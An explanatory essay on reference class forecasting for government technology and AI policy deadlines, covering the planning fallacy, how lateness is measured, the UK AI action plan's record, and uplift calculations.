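# Reference class forecasting for government technology and AI deadlines

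## Why planned dates slip

In May 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the technical standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and its replacement, August 2025, and the first standard came out only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated that month.

Governments set dates for computer systems, regulations, research institutes and laws they mean to pass. Anyone planning around such a date needs to know roughly how likely it is to hold, but the announcement seldom includes an estimate. Reference class forecasting produces one from the record of similar past plans. It grew out of work that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, dates its first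 practical use to 2004, when the UK Department for Transport and the Treasury adopted it for large transport projects.

Reference class forecasting addresses the planning fallacy, the tendency to predict that one's own task will finish sooner than similar tasks have finished. People often make this mistake even when they know how the similar tasks went. Kahneman and Tversky traced it to the way people build forecasts. A forecaster who takes the inside view works from the details of the plan, such as the steps, the staff and the progress so far. One who takes the outside view sets those details aside and asks how similar past cases turned out. Those past cases are the reference class, and the share of them that had a given outcome, such as finishing on time or never finishing, is the base rate.

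### The curriculum team

*Beware the 'inside view'* describes the project that led Kahneman to the distinction. In the 1970s he assembled a group in Israel to write a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making. Its members included teachers, some of his psychology students and Seymour Fox, dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education and an expert on curricula. After about a year of weekly meetings, the group had an outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. Kahneman then asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to hand a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

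Kahneman then asked Fox about other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch, and how long they had taken to finish from the same stage. Fox said about 40% of them had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or more than ten. When Kahneman asked how the present team compared, Fox rated it slightly below average. The group carried on anyway. The book was finished eight years later, but the ministry's enthusiasm had waned by then and nobody ever used it.

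Minutes before Kahneman's question, Fox had written down an estimate inside the group's narrow range, even though he knew the figures that contradicted it. He did not connect the two until Kahneman asked. The other members had never considered that they might not finish at all.

Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's forecast, which relied on memory, "surely a fluke". He claims only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and here it showed that the inside estimates were far off. This was partly, he says, because the group extrapolated from the chapters it had already written, which were the easier ones and were written when commitment was probably at its peak. The group also made no allowance for events that nobody could have listed in advance, which turned out to include divorces, illnesses and trouble coordinating with bureaucracies. Each of these was unlikely,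 but over a long project something of the kind was likely to happen.

### What the experiments found

One anecdote is weak evidence, even from a Nobel laureate. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) is the standard experimental test. The researchers telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were in the final semester of an honours thesis. Each student gave three dates for finishing: their most accurate prediction, the date if everything went as well as possible, and the date if everything went as poorly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis came in.

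The students estimated that they would need 33.9 days on average. They took 55.5, not counting four students who had still not finished two semesters later. Only 29.7% submitted by the date they had called most accurate, and 48.7% submitted by their worst-case date, which was 48.6 days away on average. Most of the error was underestimation, but students who predicted a later finish did tend to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

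The students' optimism was sincere rather than an attempt to look diligent, or at least it did not depend on who was checking. In a second study, with 104 undergraduates and everyday tasks, the bias was just as large among participants who were told that the researchers would compare their predictions with the results. Students expected to finish school projects in 5.8 days but took 10.7. On average they were 74% sure of meeting their own dates, and they met 37% of them.

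A third study suggests a cause. Students spoke their thoughts aloud while predicting, and on average 71% of those thoughts were plans for getting the work done, while 7% were about past experience. When they had to explain why they had finished something late, they gave causes that were more temporary and more specific to the occasion than those they gave for a friend's delay. Someone who explains every delay that way will see little reason to use past delays to predict the next one.

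In a fourth study, students predicted when they would finish a one-hour computer exercise. Those who first described their record on similar assignments were still too optimistic. The bias disappeared only when students also had to work out what their usual habits implied for this exercise and write a plausible story in which that happened. In that group 60% finished by the predicted time, against 29% in the control group. Their typical error was no smaller, at 1.9 days against 1.8, and some predictions were now too late instead of too early. Other students, who predicted on behalf of the control group, expected the exercise to take 8.5 days on average when it took 6.8. The outside view can remove a consistent bias without making individual forecasts more accurate, and it can introduce the opposite bias.

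Among students whose school projects had a deadline set by someone else, 80.6% met the deadline, but only 38.7% finished by the date they had predicted. Predicting a date did not speed up the work as the outside deadline did. A government date with real consequences may work more like the outside deadline, though course instructors probably enforce deadlines more strictly than anyone does for most ministries.

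### Three explanations of lateness

These experiments support honest optimism as the explanation for delays. If it is correct, projects should run late whether or not the planner gains anything by an early date. Delays should be smaller among people who often do the same kind of task and quickly learn how they did, and larger for first-of-a-kind projects. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) gives weather forecasters as an example of people with constant feedback and no reason to distort their forecasts. Small business owners also have no reason to fool themselves, but they get little practice, and a third of them regard success as certain when over 80% of such ventures fail. Actual time should be a moderate multiple of planned time. In the four studies where students predicted how long their own work would take, average actual time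 was between about 1.2 and 1.8 times average predicted time.

Strategic misrepresentation occurs when planners give a date or cost they do not believe in order to win approval or a good headline. Flyvbjerg (2005), in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, cites two sets of interviews in which planners admitted to something like this. A British planner said, "You will often as a planner know the real costs", and explained that high figures reduce the chance of national funding. In the United States, a young planner told the transport scholar Martin Wachs that she had estimated two to three thousand daily riders for a rail extension. An elected official told her to redo the calculation and get twelve to fifteen thousand, the number he thought a federal grant required.

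These confessions concern money and passengers. The nearest thing to evidence about dates is an example that Flyvbjerg and his co-authors take from computer games. Games companies release titles often enough to learn how long one takes, yet they keep announcing release dates that they miss, in order to hold off sales of competitors' products. On this explanation, dates slip because people have incentives to announce early ones. The worst dates will be those that compete for funds or fall conveniently before an election, and practice will not improve them. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors add that a standard election term is four years, while a large infrastructure project commonly takes ten to fifteen from the start of planning to opening, so the politician who names the date will often be out of office when it passes.

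When a project's date is chosen to suit an audience, how late the project runs depends on what that audience needed to hear, which may have little to do with the work. The Sydney Opera House had a published budget of 7 million Australian dollars, set to win approval before an election. It cost 102 million and opened ten years late. Kim Utzon, who is the architect's son and so not a neutral source, says the published budget was an eighth of the real one. If he is right, the building cost about twice what its designers expected, and the rest of the 1,400% overrun came from publishing a low budget for political reasons.

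The remaining explanation is that projects lack capacity or depend on others. The UK National Audit Office's *Over-optimism in government projects* (2013) includes among its causes failing to put skills, resources and experience in place, and failing to appreciate how much people outside the project team matter. A simple model of the second problem goes back to the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, and Alexander's *Improbable Implementation* (2008) re-examined it. If a programme needs many separate approvals, its chance of success is the product of the chances of each. Ten bodies that each have an independent 90% chance of acting in time will all do so only 35% of the time. If every body that misses gets a second try at the same odds, the chance that all ten eventually act rises to 90%, but the second try takes time, so programmes that need one are delivered late.

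Here delays should grow with the number of organisations involved and the number of unfilled posts. The slowest party determines the length of the delay, which could be zero or could be years.

Slow partners make a project late only if the planned date did not allow for them, so a planner who overlooks the approvals a project needs is also being optimistic. Limited capacity is a separate cause of delay mainly when the people who set the date are not the people who do the work, as when the Commission set a date for CEN and CENELEC, or when resources shrink after the date is announced.

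Researchers disagree about how much weight to give the other two explanations. In 2005 Flyvbjerg rejected optimism as the main cause of forecasting errors in large infrastructure projects. He argued that cost estimates had not improved in 70 years, and that it was not credible that a whole profession could fool itself for that long. His argument is weaker than it looks, because Buehler and colleagues had found that people explain away their own late finishes, and a planner who waits ten or fifteen years for the outcome gets little feedback. In 2009 Flyvbjerg and his co-authors called the two explanations complementary and expected the largest errors where both operate. In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) he still held that bias in big, strategic projects comes mainly from politics, though cognitive bias is likely to be present too. That seems a reasonable prior for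 a minister's flagship announcement but a poor one for a routine report that an agency owes to a committee.

### Why the cause changes the discount

Suppose an office promises a system in twelve months and delivers it after twenty. The staff may have believed the original estimate. They may have expected the work to take twenty months but promised twelve to get funding. Or they may have finished their own part on time and then waited eight months for another department. The delay is eight months in each case, but the office's next announced date deserves different treatment depending on the cause.

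When an office sincerely believes its planned date, a forecaster can keep the plan and stretch it. The thesis students' predictions tracked their results, so multiplying each one by about 1.6 would have corrected the average and kept the students in the same order. A date chosen for effect may carry almost no information about the work, so it is better to drop it and start from how long similar work has taken elsewhere. A standard surcharge could even backfire here, since a promoter who knows that reviewers will add 40% can lower the first estimate to match. This is why Flyvbjerg recommends better forecasting methods for planners who want to be right and different incentives for the rest, such as making the bodies that propose a project pay part of any overrun. When the work depends on other organisations, the forecaster has to lower the probability that the date will be met, instead of stretching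 the plan by a fixed percentage. The forecast also has to allow for a very long wait and be revised when posts are filled or approval is granted.

Outsiders have trouble telling these cases apart, partly because the people responsible explain them all in much the same way. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors note that managers typically blame bad luck for poor outcomes. An optimist will say this sincerely, a promoter who misled the funders has a motive to say it, and an office that was in fact held up by someone else will be telling the truth.

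Germany's motorway toll for lorries shows that people can explain the same delay in different ways. The consortium Toll Collect was due to start charging in 2003 but did not begin until 2005, which cost the government €156 million a month in lost revenue. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors blame developers who were too optimistic about the software. German politicians and journalists at the time wanted the company prosecuted for deceiving the government. In a smaller case, the European Commission had a February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk, and Joe Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that a draft appeared on 19 May. No standards body held up this draft, but outsiders still cannot tell whether the timetable was too optimistic or the Commission had too few staff.

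Comparing many projects is of limited help in telling misrepresentation from honest optimism. Rail projects overrun their budgets by about twice as much as road projects, and either explanation could account for the gap. Rail promoters usually compete for discretionary grants, while road money arrives in blocks, so rail promoters have more reason to understate costs. But planners also build far more roads than railways, so they get more practice with roads. Better evidence comes from before the deadline, such as an internal schedule with a later date, a record of who picked the public date and when, or a list of the organisations that had to act first.

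## What counts as a government deadline, and what counts as meeting it

Governments announce at least five kinds of deadline. The kind mostly determines who picked the date and who can change it. The kinds also differ in what happens if the date passes with nothing delivered, so a record built from one kind may mislead about another.

| Kind of date | Who sets it | What happens after a miss | Who can move it |
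|---|---|---|---|
| Political aim | A minister or department | Criticism, perhaps questions in parliament | The same people, without notice |
| Task in an executive order | A president, for government agencies | The agency answers to the president's staff; outsiders can rarely sue | The president or a successor |
| Duty in a statute | A legislature, for a minister or agency | The responsible body is breaking the law, and a court may order it to act | The legislature |
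| Date of application | A legislature | Nobody can miss it: the duties bind whether or not anyone is ready | The legislature |
| Opening date for a body or system | The minister or organisation in charge | The service stays closed | The same people; a later government can cancel it |

Deadlines that are political aims are the easiest to change. Publication of the UK's National Cyber Action Plan, a strategy for protecting the economy from state-backed and criminal hackers, was planned for the end of 2025, then July 2026, then mid-November, and then 9 December (Martin 2026, *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*). Nobody had to amend a law or publish a notice for any of these changes, and the latest date comes from anonymous officials.

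Tasks in executive orders carry more weight inside government, but the orders usually state that they create no rights enforceable in court. Often the only outside pressure comes from people who count finished tasks, as Stanford researchers have done for US AI policy. The White House has also made its own counts.

Outsiders have more ways to enforce statutory deadlines. A US court can order an agency to do something it has unlawfully delayed, and the EU's Court of Justice can rule that the Commission failed to act. But cases take time, and winning one tends to produce a new date instead of the finished work. The deadline the Commission missed for its high-risk AI guidelines was statutory.

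A date of application takes effect without anyone doing any work, so the question for a forecaster is whether the legislature will change the law first, as the EU did with some of the AI Act's dates. Delays by others matter only indirectly, because a legislature is more likely to postpone duties when the standards that explain them are not ready.

Opening dates are the most exposed to a change of government. Keir Starmer's government planned a digital identity scheme for the UK and had already dropped the idea of making it compulsory. His successor, Andy Burnham, scrapped the scheme in his first week as prime minister, according to *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026). Even if the team building it was on schedule, anyone who had relied on its opening date would have been wrong.

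### Measuring lateness

Measuring lateness requires a baseline, which is the version of the plan to measure against. The first public date is usually the safest choice. In January 2025 the UK government promised a long-term strategy for computing power by spring. That July, in an answer printed in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister Feryal Clark promised it "by the end of the summer". The strategy came out later that month, so the same document was late against the January promise and early against the July one.

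The on-time rate is the share of items already due that were delivered by their first announced date. The eventual delivery rate is the share delivered at all, however late, with cancelled items counted as undelivered. If a forecaster drops the cancelled digital identity scheme from the list, the remaining projects will look more reliable than the original set was.

In May 2026 Emran Mian, the top official at the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), wrote to parliament's Public Accounts Committee about promises on the use of AI in government. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) lists six of them. Four had fallen due, three in January and one in March. DSIT had finished none on time and one late, so the on-time rate was zero while the delivery rate so far was one in four. Mian set new deadlines of autumn for the other three and December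 for the two due in June. None of those five was late against the new dates. The letter dealt with promises whose timetables had changed, so these rates are weak evidence about DSIT's promises in general.

The overrun ratio is actual duration divided by planned duration. One of the UK's AI commitments, due in summer 2025, concerned "sector champions" who would help industries draw up plans for adopting AI. The Cabinet Office published *AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026) on 8 June 2026. If we count from the announcement on 13 January 2025 and take summer to end on 31 August, the planned duration was 230 days and the actual duration was 511, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio would be smaller if the commitment was only to appoint the champions, because the government had appointed eight by January 2026.

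An unfinished item has no overrun ratio yet, so an average over finished items leaves out the worst cases, as the thesis students' average did. Promises without a date have no ratio either, and can never be late. In July 2024 the UK's technology secretary promised to consult "shortly" on regulating the most advanced AI systems. The following year, according to Westminster Brief, the MP Sarah Olney asked why the consultation had not begun, when reports now put it in summer 2026. The minister had not heard the question and offered to write to her. Undated promises can count only towards the share of promises eventually delivered.

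### Doubtful cases and bounds

Most disagreements about a government's record come from items that are neither clearly done nor clearly missed. Suppose a ministry promised 20 things by the end of June. It finished eight in full and on time, finished parts of two, and published drafts of two. It postponed three to a later date, which it met. Two never happened. For the last three, nobody outside the ministry can tell whether it finished them. The table adds one kind of doubtful item at a time.

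| What counts as meeting the date | Items that qualify | Rate if all three unknowns were missed | Rate if all three were met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished in full by the first date | 8 | 40% | 55% |
| The same, or partly done by then | 10 | 50% | 65% |
| The same, or out in draft by then | 12 | 60% | 75% |
| The same, or finished by a replacement date | 15 | 75% | 90% |

The ministry could announce 90% and a critic 40% without either misstating a fact. The ministry's eventual delivery rate so far is between 55% and 70%, since only the eight items and the three late ones are complete.

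The last two columns are lower and upper bounds on the true rate. If *n* items fell due, *m* are known to have met the definition and *u* are unverifiable, the true rate lies between *m*/*n* and (*m* + *u*)/*n*, whatever happened to the unverifiable items. This range is more certain than a statistical confidence interval but less informative, because the true rate could be anywhere in it. A common shortcut is to leave out the unverifiable items, which here gives 8 out of 17, or 47%. That assumes they were met as often as the verifiable ones. Departments like to publicise success, which suggests that the unverifiable items were met less often, but some tasks, such as appointing an official, leave little public trace even when done.

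The bounds deal only with missing evidence. Someone still has to decide how much a draft counts, and that depends on what the reader needs. A company can use draft guidelines to judge roughly which of its products are high-risk, but not to establish a settled legal position. For forecasting, the strict definition is the better default, mainly because two people applying it to the same list will usually agree. It helps to score each part of a multi-part promise separately. Whichever rule a forecaster chooses, it has to apply to both the new date and the old ones.

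### The UK's 38 out of 50

On 13 January 2025 the British government replied to 50 recommendations on AI that it had commissioned from the entrepreneur Matt Clifford. The reply, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), agreed to 47, partly agreed to two, and said of the last, on copyright, only that a consultation was under way. A year later, DSIT's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), claimed that the government had "met our commitments against 38 of the 50 actions", or 76%.

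Nearly all the commitments had dates, though most were seasons, such as "Spring 2025", and people can disagree about when spring ends. One was due whenever a new digital office launched. The copyright item was due at the end of 2024, two weeks before the reply came out. Eight were not due until after the progress report, the last in the 2030/31 financial year. For 20 of the 50, the timeline promised only an update or further details. Since only 30 promised more than that, at least eight of the government's 38 successes were promises of an update or further details, and as many as 20 could have been.

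The progress report does not define "met" or list the 38 items. It refers readers to an online dashboard that shows the status of each item. The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* attributes the dashboard to the prime minister's data science team. The government was therefore assessing its own work, and it does not seem to have applied the same rule to every item.

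Clifford's seventh recommendation was to identify at least five high-impact public datasets for AI researchers. DSIT's reply promised further details by summer 2025. In February 2026 the minister Baroness Lloyd told parliament that the government had delivered six of the seven data recommendations, including this one. As evidence, she said it had published details of "kickstarter" projects to make such datasets available (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence: Public Sector*, 2026). Publishing details fulfils DSIT's promise, but it falls short of giving researchers the data. In another of the six, Clifford had asked for guidance on preparing public datasets for AI, and she could point to that guidance in published form.

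The government applied a harsher test to the copyright item, judging itself by the recommendation rather than by its own reply. Clifford wanted the UK's rules on text and data mining, the copying that AI developers do to train models, to be at least as competitive as the EU's. The government's reply mentioned only a consultation, which it had launched. Yet the dashboard showed that work on the reform had not begun, according to CMS's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a law firm's note. The count of 38 therefore mixes at least two standards and is not simply flattering.

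The eight commitments that were not yet due also distort the 76%. Of the other 42, the government had met 30 (71%) if it had met all eight early, or 38 (90%) if it had met none of the eight. The top of that range is unlikely, because a scholarship scheme due in autumn 2026 and a headhunting team due in spring 2026 both existed by January. If DSIT counted those two as met, the maximum is 86%.

Even this rate can include commitments met late, because the progress report gives their status in January 2026 and many were due the previous spring or summer. A task due in May and finished in December would be among the 38. A strict scorer using only the progress report could confirm very few items as finished by their first deadline, so the lower bound on the on-time rate would be close to zero.

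"Met" also often meant that something had been set up. The government counted designating five "AI Growth Zones", areas with easier planning and power for data centres, among its achievements, and listed moving them "from designation to delivery" as work to come. The trade association techUK welcomed the progress but noted that the successes were concentrated in foundations of this sort, while scaling up pilots and settling regulatory uncertainty were still in progress. techUK's *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026) argues that the plan's success will depend on whether people use AI widely, not on how many actions are complete on paper. Li complains in *The AI Action Plan and Britain's Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth* that dashboards record money allocated, programmes launched and reports published, but not the effect on growth. The criticism of the plan is fair, but it doesn't justify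 changing the scoring, since a forecaster who wants to know whether a report will come out on time needs a record of whether earlier reports did.

### How the regulation items fared

Regulation did worst. The law firm Lewis Silkin found that the government had met only half of the recommendations in that area. The plan has eight of them, so the government met four, compared with 34 of the other 42 (81%). One of the eight was not due until spring 2026, so the government had met three or four of the seven that were due. *In UK's plan for AI-fueled growth* (Hersey, 2026) also found the least progress in regulation.

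The first of the eight shows why compound promises are hard to score. DSIT undertook to confirm funding for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models, and to consult on legislation covering the most powerful models. It also said it intended to give the institute a basis in statute. The institute received £240 million, but the legislation did not follow, and Hersey reported that by February 2026 the government was not planning any dedicated AI law. A single mark for this item would hide either the funding or the missing law.

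Another recommendation was to make regulators publish each year how they had enabled AI innovation. In its reply, DSIT gave the date as "Initially Spring 2025" and promised that departments would ask the regulators to do it. The ministers' joint letter went out on 28 January 2026, the day before the progress report. DSIT's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (2026) names 19 recipients, from the Civil Aviation Authority to the schools inspectorate. The recipients were to publish plans first and then report annually. The minister Kanishka Narayan gave May 2026 as the date for the plans in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: Innovation* (2026).

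Some regulators then kept to the new date. The data protection regulator, ICO (2026), published its response on 29 May, two days before the end of the month, and the rail regulator, ORR (2026), also published an action plan in May. But the 19 letters were not identical. Breeden and Woods (2026), deputy governors of the Bank of England, replied on 1 April that the ministers had asked them to publish a plan and "to agree a suitable timeline in the first half of 2026", so part of the banking regulator's task was to set another date. A scorer who starts from the letters will find that some regulators were on time, but one who starts from January 2025 will find that the request itself went out at least seven months late.

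In July 2026 Burnham merged DSIT with the business department and moved its digital responsibilities to the culture department (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026). Four of the plan's commitments were due that autumn, and the department that had made them no longer existed in its old form. New ministers may well announce new dates for unfinished commitments, but the baseline for these items is still January 2025.

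## How reference class forecasting works

Reference class forecasting has three steps. The forecaster chooses a set of finished projects that resemble the new one, measures how far each overran, and uses the spread of those overruns to estimate how late the new project is likely to be. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok, 2016), a study for the Hong Kong government, describes these steps. Its starting assumption is that a new project will do no better or worse than its predecessors. A forecaster can then adjust for the project's unusual features, but only on strong evidence, because adjusting can bring back the bias the method was meant to remove.

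### Choosing the class

A useful reference class contains projects similar to the new one, and enough of them to show a range of outcomes, but it is hard to have both. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 papers on the method. In one, based on 52 projects, forecasts became more accurate as the researchers matched projects on more characteristics, but each extra characteristic left fewer projects and made the results less reliable.

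In Hong Kong, Flyvbjerg and his co-authors collected the 25 most recently completed road projects that had cost more than HK$100 million. They excluded any that had started before 1993, when the government changed the way it estimated risk.

The choice of reference class can change a forecast considerably. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, a 2020 report by the consultancy Oxford Global Projects for the UK Department for Transport, has schedule data for 340 road projects worldwide, seven of them British. Measured from the decision to build, 80% of the 340 projects overran their schedules by 57% or less, while 80% of the seven British projects overran by 5% or less. The promoter of an 18-month road scheme in Britain could therefore allow for about ten months of delay or less than one, depending on the class chosen.

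The consultants consider a class of fewer than 20 projects too small and would use the international figures instead. They say 20 to 30 similar projects are enough. De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021), who reviewed the work for the department in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, wanted that claim backed by a comparison of the method's predictions since 2004 with actual project costs.

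The same reviewers, De Reyck and colleagues, questioned how Oxford Global Projects chose which projects to pool. The consultants had put bridges and tunnels in one class after finding no significant difference between them in cost, schedule or benefits. The reviewers pointed out that small samples can hide large differences, and that the main tests compared the middle of each distribution, although planners also use the upper end.

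### Percentiles and uplifts

Once the class is settled, the forecaster calculates the overrun of each project in it and sorts the results from smallest to largest. Voth, Moseley and Hawpe, in *Delusions of Success*, do this for American weapons programmes. They ask what the planners of the SM-6, a US Navy missile, could have learned in June 2004 from the 18 missile programmes that had already entered service. Rounded to whole percentages, the schedule overruns of those 18 were:

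−15, 0, 0, 4, 8, 8, 15, 20, 22, 26, 29, 32, 44, 45, 65, 98, 98, 174

Nine of the 18 earlier programmes overran by 22% or less, so 22% is the 50th percentile. Planners call this the 50% uplift, because adding 22% to the planned time would have been enough for half of the programmes. The 80% uplift is 65%, which would have been enough for 15 of the 18 (83%). The next lower value, 45%, would have been enough for only 14 (78%).

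In general, if *X* is the overrun of a past project, the uplift for a chosen probability *p* is

*Q*(*p*) = the smallest *x* for which Pr(*X* ≤ *x*) ≥ *p*

and the stretched plan is the planned duration multiplied by 1 + *Q*(*p*). An uplift of 22% is the same thing as an overrun ratio of 1.22.

The SM-6 missile programme was planned to take 76 months. The uplifts above give a 50% date at about 93 months and an 80% date at about 125. Voth and his co-authors fitted a smooth curve to the same 18 overruns, a common way to avoid depending on single projects, and got 95 and 124 months. The programme took 115 months. The example illustrates the method well but is weak evidence that it works, because Voth and his co-authors are consultants who recommend the method and chose the example after its outcome was known.

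### An 18-month plan

Forecasters can use published tables instead of doing the sorting themselves. The Hong Kong study gives schedule uplifts for three stages of road planning. At Category C the government has accepted a project in broad terms, at Category B it has set aside resources, and at Category A the money is approved and the project is ready for tender.

Suppose a plan starts on 1 January 2027 and should take 18 months, so that it finishes at the end of June 2028. At Category C the 50% uplift is 26% and the 80% uplift is 75%:

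- 50% date: 18 × 1.26 = 22.7 months, or late November 2028
- 80% date: 18 × 1.75 = 31.5 months, or mid-August 2029

If the overruns of past roads are a fair guide, the project has an even chance of finishing by November 2028, about five months late. It has a one in five chance of still being unfinished in August 2029, more than a year after the planned date. The table repeats the calculation for the later stages and for the 340 international roads.

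| Source of the uplifts | 50% uplift | 50% date | 80% uplift | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, Category C | 26% | 22.7 months (late November 2028) | 75% | 31.5 months (mid-August 2029) |
| Hong Kong, Category B | 22% | 22.0 months (end of October 2028) | 53% | 27.5 months (mid-April 2029) |
| Hong Kong, Category A | 8% | 19.4 months (mid-August 2028) | 26% | 22.7 months (late November 2028) |
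| International roads, decision to build | 11% | 20.0 months (end of August 2028) | 57% | 28.3 months (early May 2029) |

The uplift applies to the time between the date of the estimate and the planned finish. If a project issues a new estimate six months into an 18-month schedule, it should extend only the remaining 12 months, using the figures for its current stage.

The example only illustrates the arithmetic. The Hong Kong roads took 8.9 years on average, and more than half of that time generally went on planning and consultation before construction began, so an 18-month job may not overrun by the same percentages. The class is also small, with schedule estimates for only 22 projects at Category C, so the 75% figure depends on the four or five that ran latest.

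In Hong Kong both uplifts fall as a project advances. The British consultants found instead that the 50% uplift stays the same from the first business case to the last, and that the distribution shrinks mainly at its upper end. They suggest that planners seldom revise an early estimate much, so the estimate for a typical project stays about as optimistic as it was at the start. De Reyck and colleagues could not reconcile this with their own data on the cost of UK rail projects and called for more investigation. It is therefore unclear how much a forecaster should cut the 50% uplift just because a plan has passed another approval.

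### Which uplift to use

Organisations with many projects can offset an overspend on one with an underspend on another, and Flyvbjerg and his co-authors report that most accept a 50% chance of overrun on each. For a single project, or one big enough to damage the whole budget, they typically accept only a 20% chance and use the 80th-percentile uplift. The UK's transport department bases investment decisions on the 50th percentile of cost, while its American counterpart requires the 70th. Oxford Global Projects suggests the 50th percentile as a low figure, the 65th as a middle one and the 80th as a high one.

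De Reyck and colleagues insist that economic appraisals should instead use the average overrun, which can differ greatly from the 50th percentile. At Category C, the Hong Kong projects overran their schedules by 58% on average, more than twice the 26% uplift at the 50th percentile, because a few ran extremely late. A department that added 26% to each of 20 plans would probably still underestimate the total time they took.

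Pooling also works less well for time than for money. Money left over from one road can be spent on another, but opening a road six months early doesn't help people waiting for a different road. So someone who depends on one particular date will often want the 80% figure. But that figure isn't the safe choice for anyone an early finish would hurt. For example, a supplier that will lose its contract if it isn't ready when a new system opens should prepare for the announced date, or even an earlier one.

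### Evidence that the method helps

Most tests of the method apply it to projects whose outcomes the researchers already know. In *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, Park (2021) instead looked at budgets that governments had set before work began, comparing cost overruns before and after the UK made the method mandatory for large projects in 2003. The average overrun fell from 38% to 5%.

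The study covers 107 transport projects that each cost more than $100 million. Only 39 are British projects budgeted with the method. The other 68 are American projects budgeted without it, which Park used as a comparison group. Park had no individual records for the "before" period, because British departments keep them for only about six years. The 38% comes from a review of 50 large public projects that the Treasury commissioned in 2002 from the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald.

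The 33-point fall probably overstates what the method achieved. The 50 older projects were not all transport schemes, so some of the difference may come from the type of project. The American projects, which never used the method, overran by only 7.7%, which suggests large transport schemes in those years ran fairly close to budget anyway. American budgets were meant to be sufficient 70% of the time and British ones 50%, so Park recalculated the British budgets at the 70% level. On that basis the British projects came in 4.7% under budget, about 12 points better than the American ones. This gap is a better estimate of the effect, though it assumes the two countries are otherwise comparable. When Park looked at roads alone, the gap was no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

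Park's data also limit the result. Budgets in the study include the reserve for overruns, so a smaller overrun may only mean that the budget was bigger. The data leave out cancelled projects and any cost increases before a project was fully designed, which is when Park says much of the increase happens.

Individual projects remained hard to predict. The British results ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, a wider spread than in the United States. Buehler and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their students' corrected forecasts. The British budgets may have been slightly generous, since 62% of projects stayed within a figure that only half were expected to meet. In 2012 a British transport official told the Hong Kong researchers that the uplifts were turning out too high.

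Park also used the results to settle a disagreement between two of the method's best-known advocates. Flyvbjerg had written that the method has little potential where planners distort their figures for political reasons. Kahneman told Park that it should work there too, provided an independent agency checks the estimate, because the forecast comes from past results and not from the planner. Park concluded that Kahneman was right. The data cannot really show this, because they contain only budgets and final costs and do not identify which of the British budgets would have been distorted.

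Other comparisons are generally favourable. Among the papers that Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed, a study of 420 public buildings in Turkey found that the method was the most accurate option before design work, while statistical models did better afterwards. A study of 110 transport projects in Iceland found no urgent need for the method because existing estimates were already good. A study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that the method would have stopped some loss-making dams but also some worthwhile ones.

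### How little of the evidence concerns time

Nearly all of these results are about cost. Flyvbjerg (2004) makes clear in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* that the British Treasury meant officials to correct durations for optimism as well. But according to Park, the transport department applied the method only to costs, so there were no corrected schedules to compare with actual ones.

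The Hong Kong researchers published schedule uplifts but tested only the cost uplifts. They removed one project from a class of 18, calculated uplifts from the other 17, and checked whether they would have covered the removed project, repeating this for each project in the class. The 50% uplift was enough in nine of the 18 cases and the 80% uplift in 14, or 78%. This test is very hard to fail, because about half of any group lies above its own median, and removing one member at a time barely changes that. A stricter test would apply the uplifts to roads finished later. De Reyck and colleagues asked the British consultants for a similar test but could not run it themselves because the data were confidential.

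The best evidence on forecasting duration is a comparison by Batselier and Vanhoucke, which Oxford Global Projects describes in its review for the Department for Transport. They used 56 construction projects to compare forecasts of both cost and duration. Reference class forecasting beat two standard techniques, one that simulates the plan many times with random delays and one that extrapolates from progress so far, but only when the reference class was large enough and similar enough to the project.

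The evidence is even thinner outside engineering. A 2017 paper in the review by Cantarelli and colleagues found no experimental and statistically validated research on whether the method works for other kinds of project. Anyone who uses it for a strategy document or a new law is relying on an analogy with construction.

### Criticisms and replies

Cantarelli and colleagues think none of the problems they found is fatal, and they attribute most of them to the way organisations use the method. The most common complaint is that good data are scarce. Some kinds of project are rare, private companies keep their results to themselves, and badly run projects may leave poor records. If the worst projects are missing, the uplift is too low, and a forecaster can treat it as a minimum. Scarcity is harder to fix, but the Hong Kong government designed a standard form so that officials would record planned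 and actual dates as they went along. A small, unrepresentative sample, such as seven roads that happened to finish on time, may be no better than no data, although the British consultants argue that any data are better than none.

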